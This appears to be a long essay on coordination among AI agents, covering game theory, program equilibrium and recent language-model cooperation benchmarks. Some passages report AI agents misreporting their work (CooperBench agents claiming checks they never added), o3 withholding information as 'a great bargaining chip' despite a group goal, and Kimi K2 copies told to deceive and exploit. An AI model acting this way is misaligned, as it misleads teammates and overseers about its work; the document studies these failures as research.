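Training can't remove this difficulty, since the theorem applies even to a planner who knows the whole model and writes both policies in advance. But the theorem concerns the hardest cases, and many practical tasks are easier. Goldman and Zilberstein note that the problem splits into independent single-agent problems if the agents don't affect one another's movements or observations, together observe the full state, and have a reward that is a sum of separate parts. They also give fast algorithms for certain tasks in which agents must reach a goal. The theorem therefore gives good reason to doubt that a general method will always find the best team plan, but it doesn't help much in predicting how often an ordinary team will fail.

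If agents could exchange messages instantly and without penalty, they could plan as a single agent. But Goldman and Zilberstein study messages that may carry a penalty, and find that allowing them doesn't change the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they consider.

### Knowing that the other knows

Messages can also get lost. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that a small chance of this can have an outsized effect. Suppose two agents run two halves of a payment system. On nine days out of ten, both should stay on the main server. On the tenth, the server has a fault and both should switch to a backup. These are their payoffs on a day with a fault:

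| | Other switches | Other stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Switch** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Stay** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

On an ordinary day, each agent gets 1 if both stay and 0 if both switch. An agent that switches alone again loses 2, and the other gets 0. Only Agent 1 can see whether there is a fault. If there is one, the agents' computers automatically exchange messages. Agent 1's computer reports the fault, Agent 2's computer confirms receipt, Agent 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost. The agents then choose simultaneously, each knowing only how many messages its own computer sent.

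1. On an ordinary day Agent 1 stays, since switching can never give it more.
2. Suppose Agent 2 has received nothing. The odds are 900 to 1 that the day is ordinary and not that a message got lost, so Agent 2 stays.
3. Suppose Agent 1 sees a fault but gets no confirmation. Either its message got lost or the confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25 percent, because the confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. In that case Agent 2 stays, by step 2. Switching therefore gives Agent 1 at most about −0.51 on average, while staying guarantees 0. Agent 1 stays.
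4. Suppose Agent 2 receives the message and confirms it, but hears nothing more. It is slightly more likely than not that the confirmation got lost, in which case Agent 1 stays, by step 3. Agent 2 therefore stays too.

The same reasoning applies to every later message. On a day with a fault, the computers send an average of 100 messages before one gets lost, yet neither agent ever switches, because they lack common knowledge of the fault. An event is common knowledge if everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. A finite exchange of unreliable messages can't produce common knowledge. But Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that a real player who had seen 17 messages would still not switch.

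The argument depends on the agents not having a common payoff. An agent that switches alone bears the whole loss, so staying is safe for each agent individually, as hunting hare is in the stag hunt.

If both agents lost 2 whenever only one of them switched, step 3 would fail. Agent 1 could then switch if it sees a fault, and Agent 2 could switch if it receives at least one message. On a day with a fault, this plan gives an average payoff of 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. If Agent 1 gets no confirmation, it still does better to switch (an average of −0.51) than to stay (−0.99), because staying would harm both agents if its message had arrived. The plan is therefore an equilibrium, but it is also an equilibrium for both agents always to stay.

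Agents with the same objective can still coordinate without common knowledge. Much as in Lewis's telephone problem, they could settle on either a good plan or a bad one, and a developer can solve this by telling them which message to act on, not by adding more confirmations.

### Helping at no cost

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed all of these structural obstacles and tested how language models behaved. Ten agents running on the same model worked for an imaginary company over 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who had what. Agents could send as many requests and pieces of information as they liked without penalty, and they kept a copy of whatever they sent. Their instructions were to maximise the system's total revenue and to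 cooperate.

The obvious best policy is for each agent to ask for what it needs, send what others ask for, and submit each task once it is complete. A simple program following this policy finished 204 tasks on average. Two further versions tested why language models fell short. In one, the environment made all the requests, so agents mainly had to answer them. In the other, it answered all requests, so agents mainly had to ask and submit. The figures are percentages of the program's score.

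| Model | Unaided | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking for it. OpenAI's o3 asked well but often failed to share, scoring 95 percent when the environment answered requests on its behalf and 15 percent when it had to answer them itself. In its private notes, o3 often treated information as something to trade, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues found explicit talk of withholding or leverage in 39.3 percent of o3's notes, and in none of those by Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

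They conclude that o3-mini also withheld information, but the evidence is weaker. Only 0.1 percent of its notes contained such language, and it answered almost 95 percent of requests when unaided. Automating the requests reduced its score from 50 to 17 percent, so it may just have handled a large number of requests badly.

The structure of the game can't explain these failures, because sending information is best for the group whatever the others do, just as paying into the pool was when every agent valued the group total. Some of the models plainly lacked skill. Spelling out the three-part policy in the prompt doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 78 percent.

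The o3 agents probably didn't share an objective. The prompt gave them a group goal, but they also saw a board showing each agent's own revenue. A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth 10 percent of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. An agent that valued only the group total should not have needed a bonus, though the bonus may also have worked as a reminder to share. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the claim that a shared objective removes conflict, and stronger evidence that a developer can't create a shared objective just by stating one in the prompt.

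Yadav and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its score, but they tested only eight models, too few to rule one out. All eight were from 2025, so the results are not direct evidence about newer systems.

Doubling the group to 20 agents hurt some models badly and others very little. Perfect play at that size yields about 400 tasks. The paper reports that Gemini-2.5-Pro's efficiency collapsed from 99.8 to 73.2 percent, but the first figure is the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, while the second matches the number of finished tasks divided by 400. Measured consistently against perfect play, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 79 to 73 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 from 65 to 51, and DeepSeek-R1 from over 40 to 20, while o3 stayed at about 17 or 18.

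### Two programmers and one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write code that works with another agent's, which is harder than sharing a fact. It has 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code. The features are compatible, but in 77.3 percent of tasks the reference solutions change overlapping lines. Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on a separate copy of the code, though the two can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the changes, run the tests for both features, and compare the results with those of a single agent given both assignments.

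Across five models, pairs of agents succeeded on average 30 percent less often than single agents. The gap was wider for the leading models, with pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completing 25 percent of tasks, about half the single-agent rate. On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 30.0 percent with four.

The agents spent up to 20 percent of their steps on messages. Messaging significantly reduced conflicting edits for most models, especially when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, but it didn't significantly improve any model's success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between where agents edit and what they write. In one example, two agents carefully divided up the lines of a file but never discussed the parameter values their code would use, and the merged program failed.

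The researchers also read 50 failed attempts to identify the causes. In 42 percent, an agent had clearly announced what it was doing and its partner carried on as if it hadn't. In 32 percent, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting that it had added a check that was missing from the final code. In the remaining 26 percent, the agents failed to communicate, for example when one left a direct question unanswered.

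Coordination is difficult partly because each agent works on a separate copy and can't verify what the other reports. Khatua and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible with an unknown user but unhelpful with a teammate.

But structure probably doesn't account for most of the gap. The rules allow agents to redistribute the work, so one agent could send its partner a full description of its feature and let the partner write both. Except for having to send that message, the pair would then be in the same position as the single agent. A pair that knew how to coordinate should therefore do about as well as one agent. The pairs succeed only half as often, which suggests that they lack this skill.

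*Relic* (2026), a later paper that presents a system for organising groups of agents, supports this reading. It compares Claude Opus 4.6 working alone, in an ordinary pair, and in a pair using the system on 47 CooperBench tasks. The single agent solved 26, the ordinary pair 13, and the pair using the system 28. Since the model was the same throughout, better organisation seems to have closed the gap between the pair and the single agent.

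These are the developers' own figures from a small sample, and *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) gives reason for caution. On a customer-service benchmark, it found differences of up to 18 percentage points between arrangements of agents, but none remained significant when the test was repeated. For seven of the ten recent coordination methods it reviewed, the claimed improvement was smaller than 18 points. The 32-point difference between the two kinds of pair in *Relic* is well above that, though it comes from a different benchmark. The organised pair's lead over the single agent was only 4 points. The safest conclusion is that the organised pair matched one agent, so it is unclear what the second agent added.

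### Facts that only one agent holds

In some tasks, no agent starts out with enough information to succeed alone. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of the first candidate, and each also knows a different point in favour of the second. If all the points count equally, each agent on its own knows three points for the first candidate and one for the second, but together they know three for the first and four for the second.

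Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced it in 1985 to study how groups of people pool information. *Consilience* (2026), which proposes a way of managing such discussions among AI agents, cites a 2012 meta-analysis of the human experiments. In those experiments, groups spent far more time discussing facts that everyone knew than facts only one member knew, and they found the right answer much less often than groups whose members had all the facts from the start.

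Anthropic ran a version in which groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted, over 400 episodes per model. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 percent of the time. Groups running on the other models chose it between 17 and 36 percent of the time, worse than chance, because the facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

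The near-perfect single-agent score shows that the facts were easy to interpret once they were in one place. The agents could also talk before voting, so they could have pooled what they knew. For that to work, an agent had to recognise that its own fact mattered, and the others had to give it enough weight to change their minds. Recognising that a fact matters is harder if agents don't know who else has which facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) ran similar tests and deliberately did not tell agents whether their information differed from the others'.

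Mythos 5's result is the best evidence so far that more capable systems will coordinate better, as Hammond and colleagues expect. Anthropic found that more intelligent models did better on this test, but even the strongest groups failed about 15 percent of the time on questions that one informed agent found easy.

Direct training has had mixed results. *TeamGym* (2026) trained a coordinating agent together with the agents it consults, each of which holds part of the relevant information. On 36 problems based on commercial contracts, joint training raised the average score, as graded by another language model, from 12.0 to 22.4 percent. The coordinator also learned to question every participant, although this was not part of the reward. On 26 problems based on merger agreements, it again questioned every participant, but the score rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 percent, so a failure to ask everyone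 was evidently not what limited the team there.

Agents would do better on hidden profiles if they trusted a lone voice more readily, but this could hurt them elsewhere. Anthropic also tested agents that relied on reports from several sources, one of which sometimes lied, and success depended on discounting that source. Teammates with a common goal have no reason to lie, but they can still be wrong, as the CooperBench agents were when they reported code they had never written. An agent that hears one colleague contradict three others has to judge how likely that colleague is to be mistaken, and knowing that they all share a goal isn't enough to settle this.

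## The view that shared code makes cooperation rational

A shared goal removes the reason to defect, but agents that work for different people often won't have one, as when the 100 agents at the pool serve 100 self-interested households. Some theorists think these agents would still have good reason to pay if they all ran the same program. (If payoffs are already common there is no temptation to overcome, and identical code raises a different problem, that of dividing up work.)

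Two arguments support this view, and they rest on different assumptions. According to the argument from similarity, copies that face the same choice will choose alike, so each can expect the others to do what it does. According to the argument from readable code, an agent that can inspect another's program can decide whether to cooperate based on what it finds. One assumption can hold without the other, since copies on separate servers may be unable to read each other's code, and programs from rival firms may be open to inspection without being copies.

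### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine an AI system that plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent trained in the same way on similar data. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Because the two are near-copies, each can expect the other to have made the same choice it did. Cooperation therefore looks better, since an agent can expect 3 if it cooperates and only 1 if it defects.

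The argument predates its application to AI, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. They quote a later comparison of the players to two good students who do the same sum and necessarily get the same answer. Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning "superrationality" and held that it requires two players to know only that they have similar mental abilities. Barasz and colleagues call that claim controversial, to say the least.

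Whether the argument works depends on what makes a choice rational. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome, given that the agent takes it. It can recommend cooperating even if the copies don't match perfectly. With the payoffs above, cooperating is better if the opponent's chance of cooperating is more than 33 percentage points higher when the agent cooperates than when it defects.

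Causal decision theory instead recommends the action with the best effects, which here is defecting. The twin makes its choice on another machine, and nothing this agent does will change it. Defecting yields 4 instead of 3 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. A causal theorist accepts that the choices are correlated but denies that one influences the other. Suppose a network fault makes an agent write long logs and also makes its sibling agents crash. Long logs are then evidence that the siblings will crash, but writing short ones would not prevent the crashes.

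An evidential theorist can reply that the two cases differ. The agent can check the network directly, and once it has, the length of its logs gives no further evidence about the network. Neither twin can check the other's decision this way, because that decision comes from the same reasoning that the first twin has yet to finish. The evidential theorist can also point out that pairs of cooperating copies get 3 each, while pairs of defecting copies get 1 each. The causal theorist answers that the cooperating copies did well because their opponents cooperated, and that each would have got 4 instead of 3 by defecting.

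Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, an agent chooses what its decision procedure outputs. Two copies of an agent run the same procedure, so if it outputs "cooperate" in one, it does so in the other, just as the same sum has the same answer on two students' papers. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) phrases the functional theorist's question as "what should authors like me submit?", asked by people who face the same problem with the same evidence. The theory ignores correlations that don't come from a shared procedure, so it gives no reason to write shorter logs. A causal theorist will object that a running copy can't choose its procedure because its developer already has.

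Much of the dispute disappears when the developer chooses the rule. A developer who writes one rule for both copies, and wants both to do well, causes both to cooperate by writing "cooperate", which is the right choice under all three theories. The disagreement returns when the copies have different principals who can each adjust their own copy, because each principal would gain by adding a private instruction to defect.

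Whether agents cooperate may depend more on how they learned to choose than on which theory is correct. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that the philosophical literature gives little guidance on building agents that follow evidential theory. They cite work in which a standard learning method produced behaviour closer to causal theory, and other work in which learning produced behaviour closer to evidential theory. Two copies of a model could therefore both defect because of how their developer trained them, even if the argument for cooperating is sound.

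### One hundred linked choices

The argument from similarity also applies to the pool. Let N be the number of agents and r the multiplier. Let q be the probability that another agent contributes if this agent does, minus the probability that the other agent contributes if this agent doesn't.

1. Paying costs an agent 1 and returns r/N from its own payment.
2. If the agent pays, it should expect (N − 1)q more payments from the others than if it withholds. Each of those also returns r/N to it.
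3. Paying is worthwhile if (r/N) × (1 + (N − 1)q) is greater than 1, which means

q > (N/r − 1)/(N − 1).

With 100 agents and a multiplier of 10, the threshold is 9/99, or about 0.091. At that point, an agent's payment comes with nine extra payments from others, and the ten payments return 0.1 each to the agent, which just covers its cost. The threshold is far below the one-third that the twins needed because weak links to many agents add up.

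What happens as the group grows depends on the multiplier:

| Agents | Threshold if the multiplier stays at 10 | Threshold if the multiplier is a tenth of the group size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.053 | 0.474 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.009 |

In the middle column, each agent's share of the same benefit shrinks as the group grows, so the required link rises towards 1/r, or 0.1. In the right-hand column, each payment gives every agent 0.1 regardless of group size, as when the payment funds software that anyone can copy, so the required link falls towards zero as the group grows.

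The formula doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. A causal theorist counts only the effect of one agent's payment on the others' choices. That effect is zero in a single simultaneous round, so on this view the agent should withhold payment at any group size.

On the view that correlation counts, paying can be rational even if only some of the agents are copies, because only the expected number of extra payments matters. Suppose an agent has 10 perfect copies in the pool and the other 89 agents are unrelated. If all 11 pay, each gets back 1.1 units from those payments instead of keeping 1. Paying is worthwhile for them even though the other 89 may keep their units and collect the same 1.1.

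Copies in real use are rarely perfect copies in this sense, because each works from its own instructions, messages and tool results. One household may tell its agent to protect the budget, while another tells its agent to be a good neighbour. As a simple model, suppose another agent's context leads it through the same reasoning to the same answer with probability s, and otherwise it chooses independently. Then q equals s, and paying is worthwhile if s is above 1 in 11. Although this threshold is low, an agent that notices an unusual instruction in its own prompt has reason to think that its choice reflects the instruction rather than the shared model.

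Even when copies have identical prompts, one copy's choice may be no evidence of what the others will choose, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose an agent knows that every copy pays with a probability of 60 percent, independently of the rest. Its own choice is then no evidence about the others, and q is zero. If it instead thinks the shared probability is equally likely to be 90 or 10 percent, its own choice is strong evidence about which is correct, and q is 0.64. If the two possibilities are 60 and 40 percent, q is only 0.04, too low to justify paying into the pool. The evidential case for paying therefore gets weaker as agents learn more about how their model usually behaves. A functional theorist would reply that the agents are deciding the shared probability itself, and that they should set it to 100 percent.

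### Programs that read one another

The argument from readable code avoids this dispute, because one program's content can affect what another program does. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate it with two charitable funds, each with a final $10,000 to spend. Both value climate work at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar and gets nothing from clean streets in the other town. The payoffs, in thousands of units, form a prisoner's dilemma:

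| | Other funds climate work | Other cleans its own town |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund climate work** | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| **Clean own town** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

Now suppose each fund submits a program to decide for it, and each program receives the other's source code before acting. The moves in this new game are programs, and an equilibrium of it is called a program equilibrium, a term from a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz. In the simplest cooperative one, each fund submits a program now known as CliqueBot, which funds climate work if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise cleans its own town.

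1. If both funds submit CliqueBot, the programs match and each fund gets 40.
2. If one fund submits anything else, the match fails and the other fund cleans its own town. The fund that switched then gets at most 30.
3. Neither fund gains by switching, so the two programs are in equilibrium.

A causal theorist can accept every step, since replacing the program really does change the other fund's spending.

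Tennenholtz's result covers any number of players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it as a folk theorem, a result about which outcomes can be equilibria. Programs can sustain any payoffs that independent strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

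In the pool example, every agent could submit a program that pays only if the other 99 programs match it exactly. If one agent switches to a different program, the others withhold, so it gets at most 1 instead of 10. Agents that switch as a group can't all gain either. Even if 99 of them switch to programs that always pay, they get only 9.9 each. Barasz and colleagues point to work by Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz on equilibria of this kind, which are safe from coalitions of defectors.

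Exact matching is brittle, however. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that two such programs will defect if they differ only in a comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. The funds would probably need different code anyway, to handle their different causes. Barasz and colleagues warn of "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

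The problem gets worse as the number of agents grows. As with the file formats, if each of the 100 programs has a 1 percent chance of a harmless difference, the match will fail most of the time, and then nobody pays. A matching rule for the pool that tolerates accidental differences also allows some free-riding. Tolerating one mismatch, for example, would prevent many of these failures, but it would also let one agent submit a program that always withholds and collect 10.9.

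### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that decide whether to cooperate based on what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as FairBot's axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can defect against it when it cooperates.

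Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is far from obvious, since each program seems to wait for the other to go first, which suggests that both searches will fail. Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists asked what the two programs would do, and that without hints, all of them got it wrong at first.

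Löb's theorem says that if a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can also prove P. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction. To apply the theorem, let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

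1. By the code of FairBot 1, if B is provable, then A is true. By the code of FairBot 2, if A is provable, then B is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and so is B.
3. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, it is true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this conditional from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms also prove "A and B".
5. Each search finds the proof it needs, and both programs cooperate.

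The programs may be in different languages and, within limits, may use different axioms. Critch extended the result to programs that search only for proofs below a certain length, as any program on a real computer must. Two such programs cooperate if their length limits are high enough. The five steps also apply to the pool. If each of 100 programs pays when it finds a proof that the other 99 pay, all of them pay.

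Whether copies of a program cooperate depends heavily on its default action. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) also study a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds friendlier than FairBot. This is because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the proof that two copies of FairBot cooperate gives a proof that two copies of this program defect.

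FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would gain more by defecting. To fix this weakness, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

For present AI agents, the main obstacle is producing the proof. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. One such network among the 100 agents at the pool would make all the proof-based programs withhold, since none could prove that everyone else pays.

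### Cooperation by simulation and by similarity

A program can also find out what an opponent does by running it. But if two programs each start by running the other, neither finishes. In Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution, a program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1 percent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until some program in the chain cooperates outright, after 100 runs on average, and every earlier program copies it. The program cooperates only 1 percent of the time with an opponent that always defects, so in the twins' game that opponent averages 1.03, compared with the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. The method needs no proofs, so it can work on a neural network.

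Simulating opponents causes problems when there are more than two players. Cooper and colleagues point out that a program with two opponents starts 1.98 new simulations on average each time it runs, creating what they call a "hydra of simulations" that may never end. In the pool, the figure would be about 98. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always help. In one of their three-player games, the first player has to punish whichever of the others defects, but if it sees one of them defect in a simulation, it can't tell whether that player defected first or was retaliating against the third.

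Their solution is a list of random numbers that all the programs can read. The list fixes how many steps deep the simulations go, and each simulated program starts at a shallower step, so the process must end. With this shared list, simulation can sustain almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Without it, simulation sustains fewer outcomes in some games, but not in those where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The pool has that form, so its agents could cooperate without shared randomness, though they might need a lot of computing power. If 100 programs followed the shared-list procedure literally, one decision with three steps of simulation would take about a million runs. Storing repeated results would reduce that to a few hundred.

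Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues proposed in 2023 that agents could cooperate with much less information. As Duclaux and colleagues describe the set-up, each program receives a single number measuring how similar it is to its opponent and chooses its action based on that number. For example, a program might cooperate whenever the similarity is high enough. Superrational agents also rely on similarity, but in this set-up a principal that changes its program risks lowering the score and losing the other program's cooperation.

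That threat works only if the score reflects behaviour in the game at hand. A program with one reversed line may share nearly all its text with the original and still do the opposite. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action, the programs can sustain only outcomes that were already equilibria of the original game (the theorem covers equilibria in which players don't randomise). In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. So knowing that another agent runs the same language model isn't enough to make cooperation rational if its principal can add a private instruction to the prompt.

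### Which equilibrium, and which program

Readable code makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. If all 100 agents at the pool submit programs that always withhold, no agent gains by submitting anything else, because the others would still withhold. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure equilibrium of any two-player game likewise remains an equilibrium when the players submit programs, whatever the programs can see of each other.

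Tennenholtz's theorem also allows many outcomes between the best and the worst. If 60 agents pay and 40 withhold, the payers get 6 each and the others get 7. That is more than the 1 that any agent can secure alone, so some set of programs makes this an equilibrium. The same is true for any group of ten or more payers. Every agent would rather be outside the paying group, and readable code doesn't determine who is in it. Readable code turns a social dilemma into a problem of choosing among equilibria, which the agents could solve if they had a convention.

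An agent must also know that the program it reads is the one that will act. A fund could publish CliqueBot and run something else. For a language-model agent, the relevant program includes the model's weights, the prompt, everything the agent has read so far, and the software that carries out its decisions, because a change to any of these could change its action. A trusted host could solve this by receiving all the programs and running them itself, but then cooperation would depend on the host as well as on the code.

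Conitzer and Oesterheld also see program equilibrium as limited because it assumes that the people who submit the programs are rational, and does not explain how an agent could work out for itself that it should use such a program. In a talk also titled *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer called cooperation through transparent code "a very theoretical and probably very brittle idea", but noted that Oesterheld was working on making it robust.

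### Language models in open-source games

Early experience supported that caution. Glass recounts a 2013 tournament in which entrants submitted arbitrary programs that received each other's source code. Analysing the code worked so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored it and played randomly. Language models can read code far better than those programs could, so basing cooperation on source code is more practical now.

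Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models could read the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was correct 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

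Accuracy of 88 percent is impressive for one opponent but would be far too low for a pool in which one misreading stops everyone from contributing. If errors were independent, an agent would read all 99 programs correctly about 3 times in a million. Newer models may well do better, but even at 99 percent accuracy an agent would usually misread at least one program.

The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. In each of ten cycles, each pair played ten rounds of a game, saw the results and each other's code, and rewrote their programs. The deceptive copies tried to exploit others most often, but gained only moderately from the cooperative ones.

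Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the pure payoff-maximisers became dominant.

This is weak evidence for cooperation through readable code, because the players met repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs settled on simple strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection, which can work without access to code. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. The results are more relevant to the argument from similarity, because all the players ran on the same model, yet changing their instructions was enough to produce different strategies. The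 experiment doesn't measure q, but it gives a reason to expect a low q between copies whose principals give them different instructions.

Duclaux and colleagues studied a single round without repetition, using hand-written programs instead of language models. With the proof-checking language Lean, they established what happens when any two of eight programs meet, though two pairings depend on an unsolved problem about proof length. Among these programs they found equilibria with full cooperation, partial cooperation and full defection. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, a version of FairBot with a limited proof search had a weight of at least one ninth. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs spread, and every population ended in full cooperation. When they used a slightly larger set of programs, 97.5 percent of populations did.

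They then varied transparency, meaning how much each program could learn about its opponent, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its exact identity). The programs cooperated if they assigned a high enough probability to facing a suitable opponent. When the required probability was 80 percent, every equilibrium was full defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. When the programs required certainty, they cooperated only at full transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs chosen, but the sudden change suggests that a small loss of information could end cooperation altogether.

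Glass replaced code with ordinary language. In his game, one player reads a document that describes the other player's strategy, then either splits 60 units equally or takes them all. Both players in a pair take each role, and Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so each pairing is a prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 judged how each of nine written strategies would treat the other eight and a copy of itself. Mirror, which shares only with strategies that would share with it, won. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last.

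The judge's decisions were quite stable. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the judge in 79 of 81 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. But the ranking depends on the nine strategies Glass included, most of which reward some form of cooperation, and it is still an equilibrium for every player to always take. The models also had no stake in the outcome and applied the strategies faithfully, so the setup excludes agents that publish one strategy and follow another. When Mirror meets itself, its text allows both mutual sharing and mutual taking, and the judge chose sharing. Glass attributes this choice to the judge rather than the strategy, so agents that interpreted their own strategies might choose differently.

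Two of the most successful strategies clashed with each other. Both share with ordinary cooperators and take from players that always take, but one punishes players who share unconditionally, on the grounds that they reward defectors, while the other punishes anyone who takes from such players. Although each could read the other's strategy, each took everything from the other because of how it would treat a third player.

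## The view that agents can be trained to coordinate with unfamiliar partners

Programs that can read one another's code still have to choose among many equilibria, and so do agents with identical payoffs. A convention would settle the choice, but agents from different developers may meet before anyone has agreed on one. Researchers on zero-shot coordination believe that training can solve much of this problem. They try to train agents to avoid habits that only a familiar partner would understand and to make choices that a sensible stranger would also make. The games they study give every player the same payoff, so this training addresses miscoordination but gives no agent a reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

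### How self-play produces private conventions

In self-play, a learning algorithm controls every player in a game and improves their strategies together. It produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, but it can fail when payoffs are shared. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots that must swerve left or right to avoid colliding. Each training run settles on a side at random. Robots from the same run pass safely, while robots from different runs crash half the time.

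The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The cards come in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The team has to lay out each colour in ascending order, for a maximum score of 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint token to point out every card of one colour or number in a partner's hand. The game ends after three wrong plays.

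Hint tokens are scarce, so agents that train together learn to give hints extra meanings. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), a hint about blue cards means "play the first card from the left". A partner from the same training run knows this code, but an unfamiliar partner will take the hint literally.

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, which exposes codes that work only between agents trained together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 Hanabi agents with the same self-play method, varying only the random seed and the design of the neural network. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but 2.52 with agents from other runs, a failure that the self-play scores did not reveal. For example, one agent would hint at a certain colour to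 make its partner discard its first card, but a partner from another run would take the hint as a signal to play its second card.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever without communicating. Both receive 1 if they choose the same lever and 0 otherwise. The levers have no shared labels or positions, so the strangers can only choose at random, and they match one time in ten.

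Now suppose one of the levers pays 0.9 instead of 1. If both players choose at random among the nine levers that still pay 1, they match one time in nine, for an average payoff of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both can single out, and if both choose it, they get 0.9 every time. Agents trained by self-play never learn to choose it, because partners who train together can always settle on one of the levers that pay 1.

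The gap widens quickly if more agents have to match. When N agents choose at random among the nine levers, the chance that they all choose the same one is (1/9)^(N − 1).

| Number of agents | Average payoff from a random choice among the nine | Payoff if all choose the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.0000000026 | 0.9 |

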